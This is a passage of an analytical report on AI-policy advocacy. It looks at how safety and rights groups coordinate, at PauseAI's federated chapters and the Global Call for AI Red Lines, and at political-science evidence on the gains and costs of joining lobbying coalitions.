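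The proposal includes a premortem, in which planners imagine that a project has failed and work out why. Future Matters described two bad outcomes. In the first, the network attracts too few members or adds too little to their work, either because its services are not valuable enough or because the founding members' values and habits put off everyone else. Things then return to how they were, and members have lost the time they spent. In the second, safety and ethics groups also fall out badly, which could leave relations worse than if nobody had tried.

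The second outcome is partial success, in which the network survives but serves only safety groups, only ethics groups or only one region. It might stay that limited while rival networks form among the groups it leaves out, or it might expand later. Future Matters did not claim to know which was more likely.

The premortem omits the simpler possibility that the network would never open, and there is no public sign that it did. Kyle Gracey, whom Future Matters had lined up as executive director, later reported on a different and much smaller grant, still as a consultant at Future Matters. The report describes help for individual organisations and one joint effort before the 2023 summit, when Future Matters and the former AI Safety Communications Centre brought together communications staff from American and European advocacy groups. It does not mention the network. This is not conclusive,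 because the report covered a different grant, but Gracey would probably have mentioned the network if it had been operating.

Future Matters' accounts of coordination at the 2023 summit seem to conflict. In its network proposal, it described coordination as minimal. In a second application on Manifund, for a project to advise officials, it said it had coordinated communication goals for leading AI safety organisations there and secured a robust set of shared messages. Both could be true if a few safety groups agreed on their messages while the wider field, including ethics groups, did not. But Future Matters had reason to present the summit as a missed opportunity in the first application and as a success in the second, so such documents are worth reading carefully.

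### Why sharing information did not produce a common demand

In 2025 an American advocate published an essay about "orphaned policies", proposals for governing AI that nobody was working to advance. In a reply, a member of CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA), a French AI safety centre, complained that the AI safety movement was highly uncoordinated, with everyone pushing their own idea, and that this was probably harmful. The member also wrote that many more people agreed on the risks than on the solutions.

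In its reply, CeSIA proposed red lines, meaning limits that no AI developer or government may cross, as a common cause. It argued that states would accept red lines more easily than any other policy, because even rivals gain from preventing the worst outcomes, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown during the Cold War. It added that research institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups already endorsed the idea more widely than any other, and that most AI companies had voluntarily committed to the principle at the 2024 summit in Seoul. CeSIA conceded that the existing red lines were vague and that nobody could yet implement them.

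One advocate said that efforts to build coordination among AI safety advocates in the United States had been "somewhat helpful". But the advocate added that the groups had different funders, principles and interests, and that telling them what the others were doing would not make them drop their own tasks and settle on one.

The two differ less on whether coordination is desirable than on what prevents it. If groups scatter because they do not know each other's plans, a monthly call is a sensible remedy. If they scatter because their donors paid for different things, or because one wants a moratorium and another wants better testing, a call will make them aware of the disagreement but not resolve it. The American experience supports the second explanation, though the evidence is one advocate's testimony, and that advocate was making a case about neglected policies. CeSIA's approach avoids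 part of this difficulty because groups can continue their existing work and need only back one additional demand, which is much easier to do through a public statement.

The European coalition on the AI Act had an advantage in coordinating because the Commission had proposed a single text with a timetable. Every interested group had to respond to the same articles. Advocates in the United States had no equivalent federal bill.

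### Two public statements

In September 2025, CeSIA organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society, which works on international AI governance, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Call at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Before the Call, The Future Society had asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten possible ways of governing AI.

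The Call asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcing them. It gave examples but no fixed list. Leaving the list open made the Call easy to sign, because people worried about engineered viruses and people worried about mass surveillance could each imagine their own line in the final agreement, but it also postponed the argument about where the lines should go.

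More than 70 organisations signed the Call, along with over 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Its list of *Individual Signatories* covers a wider circle than the one that joins the safety calls. The list includes the heads of ENAIS, of the training organisation ML4Good, and of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It also includes the executive directors of Globethics, an international ethics organisation, and of the Digital Agenda for Tanzania Initiative. These people signed as individuals, which commits their organisations to less than a formal endorsement would.

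In October 2025, the *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025) in New York offered at most ten places, by invitation, to test ways for the leading AI companies to coordinate on safety. Participants gave their own views, not their employers'. In December, The Future Society brought 140 people to London for its annual Athens Roundtable, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners. According to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), the speakers included an adviser from the European Commission's AI Office and a policy executive from the AI company Anthropic.

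The London participants discussed five groups of risks that might need enforceable limits:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure;
- large-scale manipulation and psychological exploitation.

They also proposed linking red lines to the reporting of AI incidents. Reports could show when a system was approaching a limit and provide evidence for setting new ones. Another expert workshop in February 2026 again discussed how to make red lines enforceable. The Call led to a series of serious discussions with officials, which most open letters never achieve, but not to the agreement it asked for. In early December 2026, a few weeks before its deadline, governments did not appear close to a general agreement on AI red lines.

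A month after the Call, the Future of Life Institute, which had also signed the European groups' 2021 demands on the AI Act, organised a second statement, the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement is far more specific than the Call and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

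The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the American right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. Members of the public could also sign. On 21 November 2025, Collective Action for Existential Safety, the Center for Existential Safety's public campaign, reported more than 125,000 signatures.

No government has adopted the prohibition. In early 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development under certain conditions, though it later said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause. The policy change prompted a coalition to plan a march in San Francisco on 21 March, past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to a participant in the EA Forum's *Existential risk* discussion, the marchers wanted each chief executive to say whether the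 company would stop developing new frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. About 140 people planned to attend. This demand is easier to follow up than a call for a worldwide ban because it is clear whether a company has answered.

The aftermath of a narrower letter from PauseAI is the easiest to trace. The letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments that companies had made in Seoul, and 60 politicians from more than ten parties supported it. Press coverage of the letter established that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google did give the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned this anyway, but because the letter named a company and a practice, readers can at least check what the company did next.

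### PauseAI's chapters

PauseAI tries to organise the people who sign statements on AI risk. Some safety campaigners have moved in this direction over the past few years. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how they borrowed protests and highly visible campaigning from causes such as climate, after the field had mostly worked quietly with governments.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 with a server on the chat platform Discord. Volunteers began groups in their own countries. PauseAI's leaders reported in mid-2026 that it had a presence in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 since its founding. It calls for a pause in developing the most advanced general-purpose AI, under a binding international treaty.

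Everyone who joins PauseAI has already accepted its demand for a pause. Its chapters therefore do not start with separate positions, and it is not a coalition in the sense used here. The problem that defeated the American advocate hardly arises, but PauseAI can only recruit people and groups who are willing to campaign for a pause.

Its leaders describe the structure as a federation. In December 2025 a small executive team under Maxime Fournes, who had built up the French chapter, replaced a leadership group of about twenty volunteers. A board supervises the team, and senior volunteers and chapter leaders advise it. The national chapters choose their own activities within limits:

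- **Common documents.** Every chapter adopts the same mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It may add to them but not contradict them.
- **The name.** Chapters use the PauseAI brand under a licence that the global organisation can revoke. In mid-2026 the global team was also taking over ownership of the web domains and social media accounts that the chapters use.
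- **The press.** Local groups refer regional media requests to their national chapter, and national chapters refer the important ones to a global communications director.

The German chapter has a set method for starting local groups. It first looks for a willing volunteer in a city. A full-time volunteer from the national team then helps that person plan a first event, travels there and helps hand out leaflets. Afterwards the new group joins a monthly call with the other local groups. The national team suggests meeting topics if the group wants them, and tries to make sure the group can survive its leader leaving. In PauseAI's early years, a chapter or local group sometimes ended because one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away.

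Volunteers learn much from other chapters. An Australian volunteer recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician and being badly unprepared for the meeting that followed. The Australian chapter now shares sample emails, compares the replies, and offers newcomers an experienced companion for their first meeting. When an Australian director suggested guidelines for ethical investors at a meeting of national representatives, a representative from another country who had worked on climate warned within minutes that companies could use them as cover, and gave examples from greenwashing. The monthly calls offer similar information sharing, but it is more useful here because everyone is trying to do the same job.

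The chapters have also worked together on larger projects. PauseAI ran its first campaign across 12 national groups in the first half of 2026. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter organised PauseCon Brussels, a training conference, on behalf of the global organisation. It had earlier proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which was held in December 2025. The chapter sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches.

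PauseAI leaves most policy drafting to specialist organisations such as ControlAI. Its leaders argue that politicians already get good briefings but lack a reason to act on them. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who told them at their Brussels conference that she agreed but needed more public support. In Germany the two organisations work closely, and both attended an event at the Bundestag in 2026. This division of labour needs much less agreement than a joint position would, because each side only has to trust the other to do its part.

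PauseAI's results with the wider public are open to dispute. In February 2026 it co-organised a march in London with several other groups, which drew about 300 people and which PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest up to then. Its leaders wrote that participants who had come because of present-day harms came to agree on demanding a pause during a closing assembly. But one attendee recalled that people at each table compared lists of worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organising groups had settled on the pause before the march. The attendee also noticed that PauseAI's speaker did not mention extinction.

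A CeSIA member also pointed out that the Future of Life Institute had won far more support for a similar demand, and wondered whether people who favour slowing down AI do not want to associate with PauseAI. PauseAI's leaders replied that a signature is a shallow form of support, and that they are building groups of people who will keep working on the issue and persuade those around them. Both accounts are plausible. Only an election or a parliamentary vote would show whether a few thousand organised supporters influence politicians more than 125,000 signatures do.

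A shared name also has drawbacks. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership, but outsiders rarely distinguish the two. One critic, whom the director of PauseAI US had repeatedly criticised in public, said in 2026 that they would give nothing to PauseAI US while she was associated with it. They also ruled out funding the global organisation as long as it kept the same name and did not accurately describe how closely the two had been linked at the start. PauseAI's revocable licence helps guard against such problems among its own chapters, but it gives the global team no say over how the American group presents itself.

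Funding changes are also loosening the federation. The global organisation used to pay all of the British chapter's costs, about £100,000 a year. Joseph Miller, who leads that chapter, wrote in 2026 that national chapters were becoming separate legal entities that raise their own funds, and that the global money for Britain would stop at the end of June. PauseAI also makes small grants to volunteers for events and other projects, but these do not replace a salary. As chapters find their own donors, the global team loses the influence that came with funding them, and its main means of control becomes the licence to use the name.

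The global team's finances were no more secure. In June 2026 it had funds until October, and a large donation then added about two months. Its leaders said they would return to a volunteer-run structure if the money ran out. A director of the Australian chapter was not alarmed, because the chapter's volunteers did not depend on global funding and would carry on, with less support, if the global team closed for a while.

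## What does a group gain and lose by joining a coalition?

A group can agree fully with a coalition's demand and still have good reasons to stay out. It may have a single policy officer, a board that distrusts one of the partners, or supporters who gave money for something stricter. Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, described groups as weighing how much they expect an alliance to improve their chances against their wish to keep their own identity. Political scientists have since gathered a fair amount of evidence on both the benefits and the drawbacks of joining. Much of it comes from the United States, and some of the fullest studies are about health care, so applying it to European AI campaigns requires some caution.

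### What members gain

The most obvious gain is time, since members can divide up the work of following a law that no single policy officer could follow in full. Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) note that scholars usually expect gains such as pooled resources, shared political intelligence, and a signal to policymakers that a position has wide support.

The evidence is mixed on whether weaker groups, which should gain most from pooling resources, are likelier to join coalitions. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025) reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023 and looked more closely at 16 that tested why individual groups join. Eleven of the 12 hypotheses that weaker groups are likelier to join were supported, but so were five of the seven that stronger groups are. The reviewers suggest that there may be a minimum size below which a group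 cannot take part, however willing it is. This seems plausible in AI policy, where an organisation with half of one person's time for lobbying would gain a great deal from sharing the work but may have nobody to send to meetings.

Members can also use each other's contacts. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2015) describes how this worked when the Clinton administration proposed permanent normal trade relations with China. Businesses in favour met every week. Two prominent lobbyists read out the names of members of Congress they still needed, and companies offered to see the ones they knew, or to arrange a meeting and tell the group. Opponents did much the same. A congressional leader's staff compared notes each week with trade unions, environmental groups and the International Campaign for Tibet, which had never worked on trade before. Dividing up a list this way also cuts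 duplication, so one office does not get five similar visits while another gets none.

The signal of support is harder to assess. Lawmakers rarely have time to test a proposal themselves, so they look at who supports it. *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* (Heaney and Leifeld, 2017) explains that a mixed list of supporters can be persuasive because groups that usually have reasons to disagree have evidently settled their differences. The same list can put off a politician who would rather not see those groups working together.

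Officials seem to respond to variety too. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analysed comments that several organisations had co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed by American federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that brought together different types of organisation. Neither bipartisan nor business-dominated coalitions had this advantage. Civil servants are not elected, so they may care more about what a coalition's members collectively know than about how many voters it speaks for.

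### What members give up

Coalition meetings, drafts and calls take staff time away from a group's own projects, as Panoptykon found during the AI Act negotiations. Members can limit the loss by choosing a smaller role. The political scientist Kevin Hula called such members "specialists" and "tag-alongs" in his 1999 book *Lobbying Together*. According to Heaney and Leifeld, they might supply some technical advice, pay dues, or only allow their name on the letterhead. A group with ten spare hours a month can join on those terms if others do the rest of the work.

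A more serious objection is that coalitions can dilute demands, because members can only ask for what all of them accept. Holyoke (2009), in *Interest Group Competition and Coalition Formation*, modelled how lobbyists whose members want different things choose between fighting a rival and allying with it. They have to represent their members and please legislators, but an alliance could bring extra resources. A union that wants workers to have a veto over scheduling software might end up backing a right to be consulted. Joining may still be sensible, because the alternative is what the union could win alone, which may be nothing. It can also keep asking for the veto in its own name, just as the signatories of the 2021 statement on the AI Act were free to make their own demands. The objection is strongest when a weak compromise would settle the matter for years. Lawmakers who have just granted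 a right to consultation are unlikely to return to the subject soon, so the union might do better to wait.

Joining a coalition can also weaken a group's public identity. Members share the credit for a joint win, and press coverage may not mention the smaller ones. *Lobbying Makes Strange Bedfellows* (Beyers and De Bruycker, 2018) examines 72 policies that the European Commission initiated between 2008 and 2010, using 143 interviews with European interest organisations. Non-governmental organisations that depended relatively little on support from members were strongly inclined to join coalitions, which would make sense if looking distinctive matters most to groups that need members. For other organisations, joining can improve their standing. The director of a long-established American group told Heaney and Leifeld that coalitions show other organisations what it can do and are "great for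 reputation building." A think tank that wants the respect of officials and fellow specialists may therefore gain from a coalition in which a mass-membership campaign would lose some of its profile.

Partners can also harm a group. One of them may publish a misleading statistic, or turn out to take money from an AI company, and journalists will ask the others about it. Groups that build links between opponents are an extreme case. *The Logic of Brokerage* (2025), which draws on a survey of roughly 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries, concludes that this role brings the advantages of an insider but puts a group's reputation and members at risk. Unlikely partners create this risk, but they also make a coalition's signal persuasive, so a group that avoids them loses some of that persuasiveness. A group can reduce its exposure by agreeing to a single narrow demand and settling in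 advance how a member leaves.

A less familiar drawback is that coordinated groups may all rely on the same strategy. For example, European groups focused on Parliament during the AI Act negotiations, which left few of them with a strong alternative when Parliament made concessions. Uncoordinated groups might have tried more approaches, including one that worked, but they often choose the same cheap tactics, such as a report or an open letter. A coalition can vary its tactics by asking one member to prepare a court case while another organises a protest.

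Groups can also join several coalitions rather than rely on one. Michael Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz studied 115 interest groups involved in the Medicare Modernization Act of 2003, which added prescription drugs to the American public health insurance programme for older people. According to the summary in Washington Monthly's *How Interest Groups Really Gain Influence* (2013), a group's influence came more from its whole portfolio of coalitions on different issues than from its work in any single coalition. But a group cannot choose its portfolio freely, because it depends on the alliances that others form.

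### Free-riding

If the EU bans an AI system, groups that wanted the ban benefit equally whether or not they lobbied for it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will often do too little to advance it, since each can enjoy the result without contributing. He thought small groups could escape this problem, but larger ones needed either compulsion or benefits reserved for contributors. Olson was writing about why individuals and firms join organisations, but his reasoning also applies to organisations that join coalitions.

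American lobbying groups have plenty of opportunity to free-ride. Mahoney and Baumgartner used data on 2,221 advocates, a large share of them government officials, who took 214 sides on 98 policy issues between 1999 and 2002. A side included everyone who wanted the same outcome, even if they did not know of one another. Half of the interest groups spent less than $60,000 each on lobbying, but 95% of advocates belonged to a side that spent at least $90,000. Government officials decided whether to lead on an issue based on the strength of the whole side, and any single group's resources made no difference. A poor group with rich allies thus benefits from their spending whether or not it joins them in a coalition.

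Some groups also free-ride after joining a coalition. Heaney and Leifeld identified the 171 most active groups in American health policy and interviewed representatives of 168 of them, as well as one representative from each of 74 coalitions. The average coalition contained 14.46 of these groups. Asked which members led the coalition, formally or through the work they did, coalition representatives named an average of 3.66, or about one in four. In a business coalition on health insurance, 8 of 12 members were leaders, while in a coalition on sexually transmitted diseases only 5% were. Founders filled 102 of the 271 leading roles, though each coalition had only about two founders.

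The other three-quarters were not necessarily free-riders, because many groups led some coalitions and followed in others. On average, each group belonged to 6.25 of the coalitions and led 1.53. Leadership was uneven, though. Some groups led as many as 11 coalitions and others led none, and large organisations such as the American Medical Association led more often than small ones. Passive members may also have contributed what the coalition mainly wanted from them, which was their name. Those who drafted the 2021 statement on the AI Act, for example, probably would not have wanted a hundred co-authors.

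Heaney and Leifeld asked one person per coalition who the leaders were, so the figures depend on that person's memory and loyalties. Groups were more likely to lead a coalition if they also sat with its other members elsewhere, which suggests that these ties persuade members to work. This result depended on the other factors in the statistical model, but it makes sense, because a group that does nothing will have to face the same people again.

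### An invented example

The following made-up numbers illustrate free-riding. Eight groups are campaigning for a public register of AI systems, and one of them, a small consumer group, is deciding whether to take part. The group values its ideal law at 100 and the coalition's proposed compromise at 60. The units do not matter as long as gains and losses use the same ones. The coalition wins 25% of the time with all eight groups and 23% of the time without the consumer group.

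If the group stays out, it can expect 23% of 60, which is 13.8. If it joins, it can expect 25% of 60, which is 15, a gain of 1.2. But if the meetings and drafting take effort worth 2 to the group, joining leaves it with 13, so it is better off by 0.8 if it stays out and hopes that the others win.

The other seven groups would see this differently. If they also value the compromise at 60, the two percentage points the consumer group would add are worth 1.2 to each of the eight, or 9.6 in all, and the consumer group would give up only 2 to add them. Suppose every member adds the same two points and all eight stay out. The chance of winning falls from 25% to 9%, and each group can expect 5.4. Each has calculated correctly for itself, but ends up with less than half of the 13 it could have expected if all had joined.

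Small changes to the terms of membership are enough to reverse the decision.

| Situation | Gain from joining | Cost | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 | 2 | −0.8 |
| A coordinator takes notes and prepares drafts, which halves the cost | 1.2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Members receive private briefings worth 1 to the group | 2.2 | 2 | +0.2 |
| The group improves the compromise, so that it values it at 64 | 2.2 | 2 | +0.2 |
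| The group has rare credibility and raises the chance to 27% | 2.4 | 2 | +0.4 |

At the original odds, joining is worthwhile whenever the cost falls below 1.2. If the cost stays at 2, joining is worthwhile only if the private benefits exceed 0.8. Benefits count towards this only if non-members can't get them. A coalition that publishes all its briefings online will help more people but give no group an additional reason to join. Many campaigners would still prefer to publish, since they want the information to spread, and must then rely on keeping the cost of joining low.

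The fourth row is a reason to join early, because a group that arrives after the text is finished can sign it but not change it. The last row explains why coalitions seek out certain partners. On emotion recognition, the European Disability Forum's objection probably changed the odds more than an eleventh or twelfth signature from the usual kind of group would have.

No real group knows its odds to within two percentage points, so its staff will judge roughly whether their presence matters and whether the work is bearable. They should also count the other work they would have done with the time, which may be the largest loss for a group with one policy officer. The example also covers only a single campaign. If a group stays out, nobody may warn it about the next leaked draft, and this could easily outweigh a difference of 0.8.

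### Do coalitions win more often?

Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether groups succeed more often in coalitions than outside them. Pritoni and colleagues cite prominent work in which groups in coalitions have more success, including Nelson and Yackee's study of American rulemaking, and four studies in which they have less success. Their review is mainly about why groups join coalitions, so it doesn't cover all the research on success.

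Some of the conflict comes from different definitions of a coalition. Of the 80 articles in the review, 59 required members to coordinate their activities in some way, and 6 required a formal organisation. Another 12 counted everyone on the same side of an issue as a coalition, as Heike Klüver did in her work on lobbying in the EU. By her definition, two groups that have never spoken can be in the same coalition. Her approach can show whether the larger side wins, but not whether a group should spend time in coalition meetings.

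A harder problem is that groups choose which issues to work on together. Pritoni and colleagues found that groups are more likely to join forces on prominent issues where conflict is high. Those are often the hardest issues to win. Coalitions could therefore lose more often than groups acting alone even if every coalition improved its members' chances, just as a hospital that takes the sickest patients may have a high death rate even with excellent doctors.

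The bias can also run the other way. Mahoney and Baumgartner point out that lobbyists, like politicians, may prefer issues on which they expect to succeed. If groups join campaigns that are already going well, coalitions will win often without having contributed much to the wins. The same problem affects a finding in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the 2009 book that used the same data. The side with more high-level government officials won 78% of the time, while the side with more campaign contributions won only 50% of the time. Officials look for strong sides before they commit themselves, so part of the 78% reflects their skill at spotting winners. The figure therefore doesn't show that recruiting an official makes victory nearly certain. Mahoney and Baumgartner did not record who joined first. Their interviews convinced them that groups usually join before officials, but they accept that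 officials can join first.

Diluted demands also distort success rates, because scholars often measure success by whether a group got what it asked for. A coalition that asks for a modest transparency rule will succeed more often than a group that asks for a ban, and its members will look more influential, though some of them privately wanted the ban. In the invented example, the compromise was worth 60 to the consumer group and its ideal law 100, but a study that counted victories would record either one as the same win.

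It is generally easier to keep a law than to change one. Rights groups wanted new rules in 2021, but by 2025 they were defending existing ones against the Digital Omnibus. A simple comparison of their results in the two campaigns would therefore be weak evidence about whether they had become better at coordinating.

### When a broad coalition helps

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. On issues that many advocates lobbied on, coalitions with varied interests, such as those combining business associations with non-governmental organisations, got the policy they wanted significantly more often than uniform ones. Varied coalitions did worse on issues that drew little lobbying.

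Junk's explanation is that when many lobbyists are active, politicians worry more about the consequences of a decision without broad support, so they pay attention to an alliance of unlikely partners. Competition also gives the partners a stronger reason to overcome their differences. On a quiet issue, neither pressure exists, and a varied coalition must work to stay together but gains little from the effort. Groups seem to act accordingly, at least in Brussels, where Beyers and De Bruycker found that alliances between business and other interests usually appeared on subjects that mattered to the public and received a lot of media coverage.

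Some evidence suggests that members also contribute more in varied coalitions. In Heaney and Leifeld's American data, a one-point increase in the spread of members' party leanings (the average spread was 4.29) raised the odds that a member would count as a leader by about 30%. Differences in members' age, lobbying budgets or type had no clear effect. The researchers note that contributions may simply be more noticeable in a mixed coalition. They also expect party differences to matter most where party is the main political division, which limits how far the result applies to European campaigners.

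A long list of supporters may matter less in Brussels than in Washington. EU advocates set up formal coalitions much less often than American advocates do, and a likely reason is that many of the officials they lobby are unelected. The groups that worked on the AI Act had better results with the elected Parliament, which is consistent with this explanation.

Junk's finding suggests using different coalitions for different parts of AI policy. Contests over whether to ban a use of AI or delay a law attract hundreds of lobbyists, and in these a union, a consumer body and a disability organisation working together are likely to achieve more than three digital rights groups. This pattern holds across many cases but doesn't guarantee success in any one of them. The broad 2025 letter against deregulation, for example, failed.

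Few politicians follow standards committees or technical guidelines, and the officials involved mostly need someone who can find flaws in a draft. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties got errors in the Commission's performance measures corrected without a coalition. Gathering a hundred co-signatories would have taken weeks and probably added little.

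## Can groups that fear different harms from AI work together?

Rights groups and catastrophic-risk groups both want governments to restrain AI companies, but many on each side doubt that the other would be a useful ally. Research on coalitions gives them some reason to work together, since varied alliances tend to do better than uniform ones on heavily lobbied issues. Future Matters designed its network partly to bridge the split. The two camps disagree about which harms matter most, which no study will settle. They also disagree about whether attention to one harm reduces attention to the other, and there is some evidence on that question.

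### Why many rights groups distrust talk of extinction

Rights groups start with harms AI has already caused. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system misidentified him, and Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes his case as a rallying point for activists. Campaigners can hold to account those who bought the system and those who acted on its output, whereas nobody yet has to answer for human extinction that AI might cause in the future.

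The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, and all four rejected the letter within days. They wrote that it focused on hypothetical future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking huge amounts of data and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and label synthetic media. They also objected to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, which they believed had influenced the letter.

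Not all critics of the letter had the same reasons. Susannah Shattuck of Credo AI, a responsible AI company, told InformationWeek that even a tiny chance of disaster called for safety work to keep pace with development, and that stopping development was the wrong response (*Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*, 2023).

Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures strengthened a second suspicion, that a focus on extinction suits large companies. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported a concern that the licensing system favoured by OpenAI's chief executive,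 Sam Altman, could give a few firms a near-monopoly. It also cited an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, which found that the media paid too much attention to existential risk and too little to problems such as inequality.

Critics renewed the charge in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation shortly before their companies hoped to go public. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the conversation had returned to existential risk while armies were already using AI to kill people (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). A company can profit from a warning and still believe it, so the timing proves little about motives. President Trump was not persuaded by the warnings and called talk of such risks a "HOAX" designed to help China.

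In Europe, *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), a report by ECNL, advised funders to take account of worries that longtermist and effective altruism groups could draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing, and to keep the people most affected by AI at the forefront. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety.) In a section addressed to EU institutions and national governments, ECNL repeated the rights groups' complaint about groups that promote concern about "existential" harms, and mentioned corporate-backed groups alongside them.

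ECNL urged officials to hear the widest possible range of civil society, with particular attention to organisations working on fundamental rights. It did not ask anyone to exclude longtermist groups. Neither passage names an organisation or describes a case in which a longtermist group caused rights groups to lose a provision. ECNL also had an interest in the report's conclusions, because the European AI & Society Fund, which commissioned the report, was planning its grants with the recommendations in mind.

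### Why many catastrophic-risk groups avoid a long list of grievances

Catastrophic-risk groups rank harms by scale and by whether anyone can undo them. A court can release and compensate a man whom the police wrongly arrested, though it cannot give him back the time, but nobody could undo or compensate for human extinction. On this view, even a small chance of extinction deserves more attention than harms that societies can survive and correct. Groups that rank harms this way can still care about both kinds. When CAIS published its 2023 statement, CAIS director Dan Hendrycks told reporters that governments were grappling with immediate risks such as misinformation and needed to confront the threat to human existence too, according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*.

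Groups focused on extinction risk worry that if they join an alliance, lawmakers will drop their demands first. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A coalition that asks for ten things and wins three will probably win the three that voters mention.

Anton Leicht, a researcher and commentator, has made the fullest case against a broad movement, beginning with *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks safety advocates have two main assets, the credibility of their experts and vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. Popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate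 people with a poor understanding of the subject would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave arguments about data centres' water use as an example.

A reader of PauseAI's strategy also objected that campaigners may gather a large, angry public, only for more skilful politicians or companies to direct it towards other ends. The reader's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up to restrain the railways and which the railways may have used to suppress competition. Rights groups have much the same fear about licensing for AI companies, though neither camp usually acknowledges that the other shares it.

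Working together also exposes groups to their partners' problems. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The 20-year-old man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, and anyone can join its server. But a children's charity planning a joint event with PauseAI would still have had to explain the connection to its trustees.

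### Does one harm crowd out the other?

In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (2026), Lisa Fenner of the University of Amsterdam studied this split in the making of the EU AI Act by reconstructing the arguments of two very active organisations. One represents traditional digital rights groups, and the other represents newer, US-based groups that work only on AI and mainly want to reduce existential and systemic risks. She concludes that civil society groups compete with each other to define what counts as a risk. She thinks one conception is likely to prevail because EU institutions leave little room for civil society influence.

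Two organisations can illustrate a division but cannot show how many groups fall on each side of it. The law also fits the prediction poorly, because it includes provisions for both camps. It requires assessments of effects on fundamental rights and places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models. Nothing in the record suggests that catastrophic-risk groups wanted the exemptions for policing, migration and national security, where the rights groups lost most heavily. Negotiators were working to a deadline in December 2023, so time spent on powerful models may have left less for surveillance, but that effect is much smaller than the one rights groups usually describe.

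Evidence on public opinion is consistent with this. In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential threats became more worried about them but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured opinion shortly after reading, so they can't show the effect on newspaper space, foundation budgets or ministers' time, which are the kind of limited resources ECNL warned about.

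Other research suggests that lawmakers pay less attention to the ranking of harms than campaigners suppose. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the final EU AI Act. Clusters of similar opinion cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Proposals about regulatory design, oversight and administrative responsibility were more visible in the law than broad ethical or strategic claims. The thesis compares texts, so it cannot show who influenced whom. But if officials mainly keep what they can turn into an enforceable duty, two groups that fear different harms could propose the same duty without agreeing on why it is needed.

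### Demands the two camps share

Besides a six-month halt, the pause letter had already called for several such duties, including independent auditing, liability for harm caused by AI and ways of distinguishing real from synthetic media. Gebru and her co-authors also wanted synthetic media to be recognisable. ECNL's report recommended research into the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, and advocacy to have the Commission designate the systems that pose them. Catastrophic-risk groups care about that part of the Act more than almost any other.

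The overlap is real for at least three policies, though each would lead to an argument over details.

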